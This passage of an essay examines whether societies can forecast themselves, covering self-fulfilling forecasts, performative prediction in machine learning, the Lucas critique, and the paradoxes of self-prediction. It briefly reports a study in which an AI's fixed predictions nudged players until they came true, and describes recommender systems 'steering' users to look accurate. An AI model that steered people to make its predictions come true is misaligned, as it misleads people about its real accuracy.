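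Other technologies become more useful as more firms use them, as a payment system does. The response function may then be S-shaped, such as $R(p) = 3p^2 - 2p^3$, which has fixed points at 0, 0.5 and 1. Forecasts that none, half or all of the firms will adopt the technology would therefore each come true. Because all three would be accurate, the ministry cannot use accuracy to choose between them. It has to decide which outcome it wants, which is a policy decision. A forecast of 60% leads 64.8% of firms to adopt the technology, and a forecast of 40% leads 35.2% to do so, so repeated corrections move the forecast away from 50% towards 0% or 100%. The chip industry was partly in this position when its companies treated Moore's law, a forecast of steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, as a shared target.

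Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, distinguishes "hermits" from "trackers". Hermits do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a busy road, so they tend to defeat forecasts. Trackers do what they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run, so they tend to fulfil forecasts. A new technology can attract both. A shop may adopt a payment system because its competitors use it, but avoid an advertising technique because they have all tried it.

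### Unknown, jumping and missing responses

The theorem shows that a correct forecast exists, but not how to find it. Palacio-Vera objects that forecasters would have to know the whole response function, including how far people will believe them, and may never learn it. A small forecasting error may also do lasting damage. He describes the economist Rothschild's 1964 model of a farm market, in which the price settles if the public forecasts are perfect but never settles if they are slightly wrong.

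His own model, in which people revise their expectations after each mistake, is more optimistic in one respect. If enough of them are hermits, a forecaster who could predict correctly in private can also do so in public, without knowing how much people will believe the prediction.

For a new technology, the most serious of the objections is probably that nobody knows how people will respond to the forecast. Forecasters learn only one point on the response curve from each forecast, and the next technology may have a different curve. All three response functions above pass through the point where the forecast and the outcome are both 50%. A ministry that forecast 50% and turned out to be right would still not know whether a slightly different forecast would have caused a small correction, a wild swing or a boom.

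The theorem also fails if the response jumps. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified example from the Covid pandemic. A government imposes social distancing if the forecast chance of a large outbreak is above 50%. Distancing is certain to prevent the outbreak, which is otherwise certain to happen. A forecast of 50% or less therefore makes the true chance 100%, and a higher forecast makes it 0%, so no forecast is correct. Governments and companies often use thresholds like this because they face yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to build a road.

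(A milder version of the problem is that shares of firms come in steps. With ten firms, no exact fixed point may exist, and the best forecast may miss by a step or so. With thousands of firms, this hardly matters.)

In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) used a general model of people trading under uncertainty to ask whether a public prediction could be statistically correct if everyone believed it. He found that such a prediction may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster relies on a very narrow class of data. So a forecaster can't assume that a correct public forecast exists, even in a market without thresholds.

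Boeken and colleagues suggest that forecasters should state what will happen under each possible response. In the Covid example, a forecaster can say there will be few cases with distancing and many without it. Both statements are true whatever the government does. Climate scientists do the same when they make separate projections for high and low emissions.

This works only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the response it names. If the forecast also frightens people into staying at home, it still changes the number of cases. A government deciding on distancing has two options, but millions of people can respond to a new technology in many ways. A forecaster would have to list the ones that matter.

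Boeken and colleagues prove that the usual scoring rules, such as the Brier score, generally fail to reward honest forecasts when those forecasts affect outcomes. Only the forecast for the chosen option can be tested. An adviser who can easily predict the results of a ban, but not those of permission, could therefore score better by making permission look disastrous. One remedy is to reward the adviser partly according to how well things turn out for the decision-maker.

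For some purposes, a forecaster can avoid the problem by looking only a short way ahead. Some Covid forecasters predicted cases over periods too short for new health measures to affect the number of cases. Such short forecasts are little help to anyone interested in what a technology will do over decades.

### Computer models that influence their own data

Since 2020, computer scientists have studied these effects under the name performative prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes a navigation app that recommends the fastest road home to drivers leaving a large concert. So many of them take it that it becomes congested. Predictions can also be self-fulfilling. If a bank's model predicts that certain customers are likely to default, the bank may charge them more interest, which makes them more likely to default.

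These forecasts differ from the ministry's in that each person gets one, based on that person's own data. The response therefore has to cover more than a single number. If $\theta$ stands for the settings of a model, the distribution map $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ gives the whole pattern of data that appears once people have reacted to that model. The average error of a model with settings $\theta$, on data that arose while a model with settings $\theta'$ was in use, is

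$$\text{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\theta')) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta')}\big[\ell(\theta; z)\big]$$

where $z$ is one person's data and $\ell$ measures the error, for example by squaring it.

There are now two ways for a model to be the best one. A stable model is the best model of the data that arise while it is in use:

$$\theta_{\text{stable}} \in \arg\min_{\theta}\ \text{Risk}\big(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\theta_{\text{stable}})\big)$$

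An optimal model has the lowest error of all once people have reacted to it:

$$\theta_{\text{optimal}} \in \arg\min_{\theta}\ \text{Risk}\big(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\theta)\big)$$

A bank can check whether its model is stable by collecting data while the model is in use and seeing whether another model would fit those data better. To check whether the model is optimal, the bank would have to know how customers would have reacted to every other model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, since the data collected while using them give no reason to change them. Merton's trade unionists likewise saw no evidence against their belief.

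Companies usually deal with changing data by retraining their models on the latest records, which amounts to the ministry's method of repeated correction. Juan Perdomo and three colleagues proved in 2020 when this works. Their condition involves three numbers:

- $\varepsilon$, the sensitivity, measures how strongly people react. If the settings change by a distance $d$, the pattern of data shifts by at most $\varepsilon d$.
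- $\beta$ measures how much a shift in the data can change the slope of the error curve.
- $\gamma$ measures how sharply the error rises as the settings move away from their best values.

Retraining leads to a single stable model if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

If the settings of two versions of the model differ by $d$, the data that people produce in reaction to them differ by at most $\varepsilon d$, so the slopes of the error curves differ by at most $\beta\varepsilon d$. Because each curve bends by at least $\gamma$, the two retrained models differ by at most $\beta\varepsilon d/\gamma$. If $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ is less than 1, each round of retraining brings the two versions closer together, and repeated retraining leads to the same model from any starting point.

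In the adoption example, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ both equal 1 when the measure is half the squared error, and $\varepsilon$ is the steepness of the response. The condition holds for a steepness of 0.4 and fails for 1.5, which matches the two columns of the table.

A company can also reduce its prediction errors without understanding people any better. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning, or fitting people's current behaviour, from steering, or pushing people towards behaviour that is easier to predict. When a video site predicts that a visitor will like a video and therefore displays it prominently, the visitor is more likely to watch it. The company then records a successful prediction, although part of the success came from where it placed the video.

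### Calibrated forecasts that explain nothing

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) improves on the 1954 theorem. It proves that a forecaster can always find calibrated forecasts efficiently, as long as the outcome stays within fixed limits. This holds however people react to the forecast, even if a small change in it makes their response jump.

In one suitable method, the forecaster adds up past errors before each new forecast, giving more weight to those from similar cases and similar forecasts. The forecaster then picks the number at which the weighted errors cancel out, or 0 or 1 if they never do. Like the 1954 proof, this one relies on a continuous curve that has to cross zero. But here the forecaster determines the curve by choosing the weights, so it can be continuous even if society's response is not. After many rounds, the forecaster has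 a collection of past forecasting rules and picks one at random for each new case.

Perdomo also showed how little this may achieve. In a simple version of his example, a council will either approve a tram line or reject it. The true chance of approval is one percentage point higher than a newspaper's forecast if that forecast is 50% or less, and one point lower if it is above 50%, so no single forecast is correct. But the newspaper can toss a coin for each such decision to choose between publishing 50% and publishing a tiny fraction more. The true chance is then 51% half the time and about 49% the other half, so the forecasts are right on average.

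These forecasts are useless because the council's decisions are as unpredictable as coin tosses. The average squared error is about 0.25, the highest that any fixed forecast could produce here. If the newspaper always said 0% instead, the council would approve only 1% of tram lines, and the average squared error would be 0.01. The newspaper would be slightly miscalibrated but almost always right, because its forecasts would have led the council to reject nearly every tram line. Always saying 100% would be just as accurate, and would lead the council to approve nearly all of them.

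The imaginary forecaster who gave a 29% chance of rain every day was also calibrated but not useful, though that forecaster had no effect on the rain. A newspaper with this much influence has to choose between informing people about an uncertain decision and making it predictable.

Perdomo's method also needs many similar cases. Its error shrinks with the square root of their number, so making a forecast ten times as accurate takes a hundred times as many cases. The method therefore suits banks and video sites, which have millions of cases, better than it suits anyone forecasting what a new technology will do to society.

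### The Lucas critique

In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas made a related argument that Perdomo describes as a turning point in macroeconomics. The Lucas critique is that a pattern in past data may disappear when a government bases a policy on it, because the pattern reflects how people behaved under the old policy, and they will adjust to the new one.

The standard example is the link between inflation and unemployment. Suppose that unemployment falls when inflation is higher than people expected:

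$$u = 5 - 0.5(\pi - \pi^e)$$

Here $u$ is the unemployment rate, $\pi$ is inflation and $\pi^e$ is the inflation people expect, all in per cent. For many years people expect inflation of 2%, and actual inflation varies around it. A statistician studying those years will find that $u = 6 - 0.5\pi$. This formula fits the past perfectly, and it implies that the government could cut unemployment from 5% to 3% by raising inflation from 2% to 6%. If the government tries this, it may work for a while. Then people come to expect 6%, and unemployment returns to 5% while inflation stays higher than before.

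This can happen even if the statistician never publishes the forecast, because people react to the policy based on it. Policies on technology can fail for the same reason. A government that subsidises electric cars for one year may see sales jump, partly because buyers hurry to use the subsidy before it ends. If it then makes the subsidy permanent and expects sales to stay that high, it will be wrong, because buyers no longer need to hurry.

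Economists responded by trying to build models from things that a policy does not change, such as what people want and what they can afford. This is harder with new technologies, because a technology can change what people want, as in Heinlein's example of cars and courtship.

### Evidence from elections, songs and AI predictions

None of this mathematics shows how strongly people react to real forecasts. That is hard to measure, because an accurate forecast and a self-fulfilling one look the same afterwards. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs, 2011) proposes testing whether a different belief would have led to a different outcome. A bank that was already insolvent, for example, would have failed whatever its depositors believed. The clearest way to apply the test is to change people's beliefs at random. Psychologists did this by choosing pupils at random, telling their teachers that these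 pupils had unusual potential, and comparing them with the rest at the end of the year.

Annenberg School for Communication's *Probabilistic Forecasting Can Mislead Voters About Certainty of Election Outcomes* reports that forecasters gave Hillary Clinton a 70–99% chance of winning the US presidency in 2016, which led many people to think her victory was guaranteed. A chance of winning sounds much more decisive than a share of the vote. For example, a candidate in a two-way race who is forecast to get 52% of the vote, with a typical error of two points, has about an 84% chance of winning.

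In experiments reported in *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2021) found that election forecasts expressed as chances of winning made people more certain of the result, confused many of them and reduced turnout. They also found, in survey data from 2016, that people who expected a decisive result were less likely to report having voted. The survey is weaker evidence than the experiments, because people who take little interest in politics might be both less likely to vote and less aware that a race is close.

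Two large field experiments in the United States provide evidence against a strong effect. In one, economists contacted more than 16,000 voters in 13 states before the 2010 elections for governor and told some of them about a poll showing a close race. If people stay at home because they think the result is settled, news of a close race should make them more likely to vote. The economists found no evidence in either experiment that it did. Perhaps forecasts of near-certain victory discourage voters more than news of a close race encourages them, but the simpler explanation is that most people vote or stay at home for other reasons.

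To reverse an election result, the effect would also have to be large and lopsided. If a candidate leads 52% to 48%, a tie would require about one in thirteen of that candidate's supporters to stay at home, and none of the rival's.

The evidence from music is stronger. After the experiment with eight separate charts, Salganik and Watts ran another that reversed the download counts, so that visitors saw the least popular songs as the most popular. For most songs the false popularity became real, although the very best songs recovered in the long run. Biggs argues that experiments like this one set a lower bound on the effect of beliefs, since a listener who thinks a song is the biggest hit in the country will feel more pressure than one who sees a number on an unfamiliar website. People in experiments are also suspicious of what they are told. In a caffeine study, a third of the participants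 who were correctly told they had received a placebo believed they had taken caffeine.

*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) reports a laboratory study in which 201 people played five rounds of a game based on Newcomb's paradox. In the standard form of the puzzle, a player can take a closed box alone or take it together with a smaller sum in plain view. The closed box contains a large prize only if the predictor predicted that the player would take it alone. In the study, an AI always predicted one box for one group and two boxes for the other, regardless of the players' behaviour. The players' choices moved towards the predictions, so the AI appeared to become more accurate without any improvement. Ordinary learning explains some of this shift, because a player who is always predicted to take both boxes will keep finding the closed box empty and will soon learn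 to take the visible money as well.

Prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a public forecast, might influence events too. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) describes how traders, journalists, donors and politicians could all adjust their behaviour to a price, especially if no poll or expert consensus competes with it. Researchers have not yet managed to separate the effect of prices on events from that of everything else people read, including the news that moves the prices. After an inflation report in April 2024, for example, the implied chance that the US central bank would cut interest rates in June fell from about 50% to 19.4% in a day.

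In some prediction markets, people ask about their own plans and can help make the forecast come true. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) covers 6,150 markets in which 1,660 people asked about their own futures. The answer was yes 4.4 percentage points less often than the final prices implied. So the crowd's optimism was not fully self-fulfilling, even though the people concerned could see it. It may still have helped some of them, but to find out, researchers would have to show randomly chosen people a different price.

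### Harari's claim about systems that react

Harari's claim that a system which reacts to predictions can never be predicted accurately is too strong. The 1954 theorem gives conditions under which an accurate public forecast must exist, and a forecaster who does not publish the forecast avoids the problem. Reactions can also be too weak to matter much. Pollsters have often published accurate election forecasts, even though voters could react to them.

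Even his oil example does not support his point. Once the traders have pushed today's price up to the forecast $100, it will still be about $100 tomorrow if no other news arrives, so the forecast will have been correct. But the traders have removed the forecast's skill, because assuming that tomorrow's price will match today's would now work just as well. This is a real limit on forecasting in markets, and it exists because traders can profit from any predictable change and remove the change by doing so.

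Most social consequences of technology are not like this. Someone who correctly forecast in 1900 that cars would spread cities outward might have made money by buying farmland, but the purchase would not have stopped the suburbs and might have brought them sooner. A town that heard the forecast could have changed its plans for roads and railways, and the forecaster would then have needed to know how those plans would change.

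Harari's argument is stronger for revolutions. A government can react to a credible forecast of a revolution much as the government does in the Covid example, so there may be no forecast that would remain correct once published. A conditional forecast could still be accurate if the forecaster knew what the government might do and how the public would respond. Some systems are even harder to forecast because their builders designed them to act contrary to any forecast they receive. For most technologies, the practical obstacle is that nobody knows how people will respond until they have had time to do so.

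## Why no forecaster inside a society can know all of it

A ministry that knew exactly how everyone would respond to its forecasts would still have to forecast itself. It is an embedded forecaster, meaning that its staff, computers and decisions are part of the society it forecasts. Several philosophers and scientists have argued that for this reason alone no society can know itself completely, however good its data and theories become.

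### A model that has to contain itself

Suppose the ministry builds a computer model of its whole society, accurate down to every person and machine. The computer is one of those machines, so the model has to include the computer and the model running on it. That copy of the model must contain another copy, and so on without end. Ministers will also read the results and change their plans, so the model has to include its own effects.

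A model can contain a full description of its own design without containing endless copies of itself, just as programmers can write a program that prints its own complete text. But a computer cannot have a separate record for every possible state of a larger system that includes it. If its memory consists of $n$ switches, it can be in $2^n$ different states. If describing the rest of society takes another $m$ switches, the whole society can be in $2^{n+m}$ states. The computer has too few states to represent each one separately, so its model has to leave something out.

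This need not matter much. The simulation of daily travel in Switzerland could safely ignore the computer it ran on.

Hayek made a similar argument about the brain in *The Sensory Order*, his 1952 book on psychology. He thought that explaining is a kind of classifying, and that a classifying machine must be more complex than the objects it classifies. A machine that sorts objects by length has to respond differently to many lengths, while each object has only one. If an object can have or lack each of ten properties, there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ kinds of object, and the machine needs a response for every kind. Hayek also described a calculator whose display stops at 999,999,999. That total alone is the sum of 500 million different pairs of numbers, so the number of sums the calculator can do is far larger than any number it can display.

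Hayek concluded that no brain can fully explain itself or another brain of equal complexity. A more complex brain might explain ours, but it could not explain itself. People could still reach what he called an "explanation of the principle", a general understanding of how brains work that does not predict particular thoughts. *Beyond Complexity* (2011) notes that commentators often use his conclusion about the brain to support his social philosophy, which opposes attempts to redesign society by reason alone. Hayek regarded the limits of meteorology as practical, so researchers could hope to keep pushing them back, but he regarded the brain's limit as absolute.

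The argument has a gap. A machine that can classify every possible object needs far more categories than any one object belongs to, but predicting one particular brain does not require a response for every possible brain. A computer can simulate another of the same model exactly, given enough extra memory and time. Hayek accepted that people might one day build a machine that predicts what a brain will do, just as they build calculators that solve problems nobody has solved before.

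A machine like that would get round the limit for a single brain but not for a society, because the machine would itself be part of the society. At best, people would know everything about their society except what the machine was going to do and how they would react to it.

### Popper's arguments of 1950

In 1950 Karl Popper tried to show that even in a world governed by classical physics, no predicting machine could fully predict its own future. Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, find three arguments in his paper and reject them all. Two of them resemble the argument about the self-containing model. Popper held that a physical machine cannot describe its own activity of describing, and that it cannot hold enough information about itself to make accurate predictions. Rummens and Cuypers accept that real machines have such limits, but they ask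 whether a limit would remain however much memory and speed a machine had, and these two arguments cannot settle that.

Popper's other argument uses a theorem of the logician Kurt Gödel, who proved that a consistent mathematical system rich enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Popper imagined asking a computer whether it would later be able to answer a question of this type about the information it would then have. The computer cannot work this out in advance. Rummens and Cuypers reply that engineers could build a better computer that prints an error message whenever anyone asks it a mathematical question. That computer could easily predict that it would print the message. So Popper showed that the computer could not answer a certain mathematical question, which does not prove that there is a physical event it could not predict.

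### A forecast that defeats itself

From 1960 Donald MacKay, a British physicist who studied the brain, made a different argument, which *Libertarian free will and quantum indeterminism* (2012) sets out in steps. In this argument, a scientist examines Alice's brain and predicts what she will choose. If Alice hears the prediction and believes it, her brain changes, so the facts behind the prediction are out of date. The scientist could make a new prediction that allows for her reaction, but Alice could hear that one too and do the opposite.

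MacKay concluded that nothing about Alice's choice is settled until she makes it. Rummens and Cuypers think this conclusion is too strong, because even if her choice depends on whether she hears the prediction, physical laws may still determine both what she hears and what she chooses.

Jenann Ismael's *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (2019) uses the example of a box with a red light and a green light. The box takes in a prediction of the colour it will show and then shows the other colour. Let $P$ be the colour a forecaster predicts at eleven o'clock and $A$ the colour the box shows at noon.

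1. The forecast is correct only if $P = A$.
2. Somebody feeds the forecast into the box before noon.
3. The box then shows the other colour, so $A = \text{not-}P$.
4. A correct forecast would therefore need $P = \text{not-}P$, which neither red nor green can satisfy.

Philosophers call this the paradox of predictability. Anyone who knows a little electronics could build the box, so the paradox doesn't depend on free will. It also arises even if the forecaster knows every wire in the box and has unlimited computing power, so it doesn't depend on ignorance. Suppose the forecaster always says "red" when it can't find a correct answer. Everyone can then work out that it will say "red" and the box will show green. The forecaster can work this out too, but it can't correct its answer, because if it said "green" the box would show red.

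Chaos does not explain the failure. Dorst, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, notes that an engineer can design a box that small measurement errors do not affect. A forecaster with rough instruments could then easily predict what the box will do, provided nobody tells the box the prediction.

Some philosophers thought that a fast enough forecaster could avoid this problem by waiting until the box had no time left to react. Rummens and Cuypers reply that someone who waits that long is hardly predicting anything, so they set a time by which the forecast must be ready. Forecasts of a technology's effects face the same problem. They are most useful when they leave people time to act, but people can use that time to prove them wrong.

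Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, argued that a forecast of someone's behavior can fail even if nobody announces it. A contrary person with the same information as the forecaster and enough computing power can work out the forecast and then do something else. Poker players and generals try to do this to their opponents. Scriven inferred that the information cannot imply any correct forecast of what the person will do.

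### Forecasting from outside and from inside

According to Rummens and Cuypers, Scriven did not distinguish between two kinds of predictability. In a world with fixed laws, an observer outside the world could predict everything in it, as Laplace's intelligence was supposed to. They call this external predictability. Embedded predictability means that a person or machine inside the world could do the same, and fixed laws do not guarantee this.

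Let $U_0$ be the state of the world at the start. The laws determine from it both what the embedded forecaster says and what the box does:

$$P = g(U_0), \qquad A = h(U_0)$$

An outside observer makes a separate forecast, $P^*$. Nothing in the world depends on $P^*$, so the observer can always choose it to equal $A$. In the example, the observer sees that the forecaster will say "red" and the box will show green, and correctly predicts green. The embedded forecaster needs $P = A$, but the laws have already fixed both. The forecast will be right only if they happen to agree, and the box ensures that they do not.

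Every real forecaster is inside the world, yet astronomers predict the position of Jupiter very well. Rummens and Cuypers explain that an astronomer's calculations do affect Jupiter's orbit, since everything with mass exerts some gravity, but the effect is far too small to matter. Weather forecasters' computers give off heat, and in a chaotic atmosphere even a little heat may change the weather some weeks later. But that heat is just one more small disturbance that nobody can track, whereas people can read a forecast about their society and do the opposite of what it predicts.

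Rummens and Cuypers go on to claim that when an action depends on the forecast, a correct forecast will exist only in exceptional cases. This seems too pessimistic. A box with two lights can follow only four rules: always show red, always show green, match the forecast or reverse it. Only the last rule leaves no correct forecast. If there are $n$ options and somebody picks a rule at random, the chance that no forecast is correct is

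$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)^n$$

which is 25% for two options and approaches 37% as the number of options grows. People don't pick their reactions at random, so these figures are not estimates for any real society. But they show that a forecast can influence an action without defeating itself.

### Gijsbers and the halting problem

The paradox closely resembles a result in computer science. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. Dorst explains the proof by supposing that somebody had written such a checking program. A programmer could then write a second program that runs the checker on itself and does the opposite of what the checker predicts. This second program runs for ever if the checker predicts that it will stop, and stops if the checker predicts that it will run for ever.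 The checker is wrong either way, so it cannot exist.

The philosopher Victor Gijsbers argues that this likeness explains the paradox. *Uncomputability and free will* (2012) develops the comparison by describing a contrary person as a program that receives a prediction about itself and falsifies it. A general method for predicting such agents would also solve Turing's problem, so no such method can exist. In *A Turing test for free will* (2013), the physicist Seth Lloyd applies the comparison to ordinary decisions. People who start thinking about a choice cannot be sure that they will reach a conclusion.

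But the red and green box is simple enough for anyone to compute what it will do, including the forecaster whose prediction it defeats, so uncomputability cannot explain every case of the paradox. Ismael makes a similar objection to Lloyd. A forecaster that could solve the halting problem would still face the paradox, because people could learn its forecast and act against it. Turing's theorem also concerns programs that may run for ever, whereas questions about a society usually have a deadline. One can find out whether a program will stop within an hour by running it for an hour, although the answer would then come too late to be a forecast.

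### Wolpert's two theorems

*Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (Wolpert, 2017) proves two limits that hold even without a contrary box. They apply to anything that answers yes-or-no questions about the world, whether by predicting, observing or remembering.

Let $u$ be one possible history of the entire world. In that history a forecaster considers a question $X(u)$ and gives an answer $Y(u)$, which is $1$ for yes and $-1$ for no. Let $\Gamma(u)$ be some fact about the world, such as the number of cars in Paris at noon. The forecaster can infer this fact if, for every value $\gamma$ that it might have, there is a question $x$ for which

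$$X(u) = x \quad\text{guarantees that}\quad Y(u) = 1 \text{ exactly when } \Gamma(u) = \gamma$$

So whenever someone asks the forecaster that question, the answer has to be right, whatever else is true of the world.

Wolpert's first theorem is that for every forecaster there is some fact it cannot infer. Suppose a forecaster is asked whether its answer to this very question will be no. Both yes and no would be wrong. If $Y$ is the forecaster's answer, with $1$ for yes and $-1$ for no, a correct answer would need $Y = -Y$, which is impossible.

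The same problem arises with questions about ordinary events. Suppose a newspaper always reports the ministry's answers accurately. At eleven o'clock someone asks the ministry whether the noon edition will report that it answered no. The ministry cannot answer correctly, even though the question is only about what a newspaper will print an hour later. The theorem holds even in a finite world without chaos, however much computing power the forecaster has. A second forecaster might well predict the ministry's answer. But if the ministry hires that forecaster and uses its advice, the two together count as one larger forecaster, which will be unable to answer some other question correctly.

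The second theorem concerns forecasters that try to predict each other. Wolpert assumes that they are independent, in the sense that a question put to one never restricts which questions people can put to the other. Ask a regulator whether a company will answer yes, and at the same time ask the company whether the regulator will answer no. If the regulator is right, their answers are the same:

$$Y_{\text{regulator}} = Y_{\text{company}}$$

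If the company is right, their answers are opposite:

$$Y_{\text{company}} = -Y_{\text{regulator}}$$

The two equations cannot both hold, so in any group of independent forecasters, at most one can infer the answers of all the others. A society therefore cannot arrange for all its forecasters to predict one another perfectly.

Wolpert's definition counts a forecaster as inferring a fact even if it is right by accident, which makes the theorems stronger. But a forecaster that gets a fact right in 99 out of 100 possible histories does not count, although most governments would find it very useful. The questions that produce the contradictions are also about the forecasters' own answers. Neither theorem gives any reason to think that a ministry cannot predict the number of cars in Paris.

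### Why some public forecasts still come true

These results are consistent with the 1954 theorem that at least one public forecast comes true if the outcome changes continuously with the forecast. The theorem does not apply to a box that switches between red and green. Even if the forecaster may state a probability of green, the box's response jumps from one colour to the other, as the government's did in the Covid example. If the box instead showed green at random with probability $1 - p$ whenever the forecast probability was $p$, a forecast of 50% would be exactly right.

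A crowd can smooth out a jump even if every person in it behaves like the original box. Suppose 10,000 drivers hear a forecast of what share of them will cross a bridge, and each stays away if the forecast is above a personal limit. If everyone's limit is 50%, all the drivers cross when the forecast is 50% or less, and none cross when it is higher, so no forecast comes true. But if their limits are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, half the drivers cross when the forecast is 50%. That forecast is correct for the crowd, even though every driver could still prove a forecast about their own crossing wrong.

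Scriven objected that voters' reaction to an election forecast may jump at 50%, where the forecast winner changes. Suppose 54% of voters prefer candidate A, but 8% of all voters would switch from A to B if a forecast showed A winning. Any forecast above 50% for A then produces a result of 46%, and any other forecast produces 54%, so every forecast is wrong. If only 2% of voters would switch, a forecast of 52% would come true. The forecaster therefore has to find out how many people would react, which can't be worked out by logic alone.

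### What a society can still know about itself

A forecaster can avoid the paradox by keeping the forecast secret, for example by sealing it in an envelope and opening it after the event. As Scriven put it, "Secret predictions are still predictions." The box with two lights is perfectly predictable when the forecast is kept secret.

Keeping a forecast secret would help governments less than it sounds, because people can often work out the forecast from what the forecaster does. In one of Scriven's examples, an insurance agent refuses to insure a driver with a terrible record. The driver understands without being told that the agent expects another accident, and may start to drive more carefully. Similarly, if a ministry secretly forecasts that a new machine will put most typists out of work and then opens retraining centres for them, the typists will know what it expects. A secret forecast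 is also what a few officials know about everybody else, and it would be odd to call that a society's knowledge of itself.

Approximate forecasts are harder to defeat. If a contrary person has a hundred options and the forecaster names one, an observer can predict with some confidence that the person will choose one of the other ninety-nine. That prediction is nearly worthless, and Scriven stresses that forecasts generally become safer as they become vaguer. But a vague forecast can still be useful, as with the forecast that cars would spread cities outward.

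Forecasts of totals and averages are safer still when no single person has much effect on the result. One contrary driver in a city of a million changes the share of people who own cars by only a ten-thousandth of a percentage point. But Scriven warned that one rich person determined to prove a forecast wrong might succeed. The reliability of these forecasts therefore depends heavily on how widely power is spread in a society. No single user of a social network could noticeably change how many people use it, but its owner could make almost any forecast of that number wrong by closing the network.

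Planners can also do without forecasts of their own decisions. Ismael points out that some questions about oneself are impossible to get wrong. If someone asks a forecaster what it is about to answer, any answer will be correct. She thinks decisions are similar, because people learn what they will decide by deciding it. A minister considering whether to permit a technology can ask what would follow from each option without first predicting which one they will choose, so they need only conditional forecasts. This removes much of the difficulty about a model that has to contain its user, at least for the person making the decision, though everyone else still has to guess what the minister will do.

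Ismael also claims that a forecast's effects on what it describes are negligible in cosmology but "extremely disruptive in the social domain", and mentions elections and the stock market. The paradox cannot show how common such disruption is, and the field experiments on American voters suggest that it can be slight.

So every forecaster inside a society will be unable to answer some question about it correctly, even if another forecaster can, and better data, theories or computers will not change that. But the proven examples are unusual. A social consequence of a technology would be unpredictable for this reason only if forecasts reached people who could change the outcome, and those people reacted in a way that made every possible forecast wrong. A company might react this way to forecasts of when it will launch a product. This is much harder to imagine for changes that millions of people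 bring about over decades. For example, few people in 1892 foresaw traffic jams, but this was not because a forecast would have prevented them.

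## Why inventions cannot be foreseen and some technical trends can

Even if nobody reacted to forecasts, a society might be unable to foresee its future, because people keep making discoveries that change how they live. Karl Popper thought that this made the course of history logically impossible to predict. His argument is strong against claims to foresee an invention in detail, but weaker against forecasts of how cheap or capable a technology will become, some of which have been fairly accurate.

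### Popper's argument from the growth of knowledge

Popper's target was historicism, his name for the belief that history follows laws from which social scientists can predict its course. Marxism was his main example. He first criticised historicism in articles in 1944 and 1945, but later decided that he had shown only that it was a poor method. In the preface to the book version, *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he added what he considered a refutation:

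1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict by scientific methods how knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So no science of history can make predictions in the way that physics does.
5. So historicists are attempting something impossible.

Few people would dispute that knowledge influences history, but the claim that nobody can predict its growth is harder to establish. Popper's informal argument for it, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* quotes, is that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Someone who could state tomorrow's discovery today would already have made it. Popper also believed he could prove that no scientist or machine can predict its own future results, but he relied on his 1950 arguments about predicting machines, which Rummens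 and Cuypers reject.

Popper also had to explain why astronomers can predict eclipses if historians cannot predict revolutions. He noted that most scientific predictions are conditional. An astronomer turns a conditional prediction into a definite date by adding the current positions of the Sun, Moon and Earth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper thought this method works over long periods only for systems that are isolated, stationary and recurrent, like the solar system. The atmosphere fits this description less well because it never quite repeats itself, and a society fits it worst because each discovery adds something new.

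### MacIntyre's wheel

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre gave the best-known illustration of Popper's point in *After Virtue* (1981). Someone in the Old Stone Age predicts that the wheel will be invented within ten years. A companion asks what a wheel is. To answer, the forecaster has to describe a rim, spokes and a hub. In doing so the forecaster invents the wheel, so nobody can invent it later.

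MacIntyre applied this only to radically new concepts. Someone who already has wheels can easily predict bigger ones. He also thought historians can often explain an invention afterwards, so an unpredictable event need not be mysterious.

MacIntyre named three other sources of unpredictability. People can't predict decisions they haven't made yet, which makes it hard to predict anything that depends on those decisions. They also try to outguess one another while hiding what they know, as Holmes and Moriarty did. Finally, pure accidents can have large effects, as in Klaas's story of the holiday in Kyoto. But MacIntyre thought that parts of social life were predictable. For example, people keep to timetables and catch more colds in winter.

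MacIntyre was challenging the authority of managers and officials who claim to know how to control society. Blakely's *New Left Humanism, Analytic Philosophy, and Aristotle* traces MacIntyre's criticism of the social sciences to a radical, anti-elitist humanism that began in the first British New Left.

### What a forecaster can know about a discovery in advance

The wheel story depends on the companion's question. A forecaster who predicted only that someone would find an easier way to move heavy loads could have been right without inventing anything. Similarly, in 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem and explained exactly what would count as one. Anyone could then have bet on whether a solution would arrive by 2030, or even guessed that smooth flow can break down, without any idea of the proof that an AI system found in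 2026.

So Popper's argument rules out stating the content of a discovery before anyone makes it, but it doesn't rule out forecasting that someone will solve a problem, or when. Forecasters can sometimes describe an invention in outline too. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* mentions people at the beginning of the twentieth century who predicted television without knowing how to build a set. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a novel published in 1914, although his bombs, unlike real ones, went on exploding for days.

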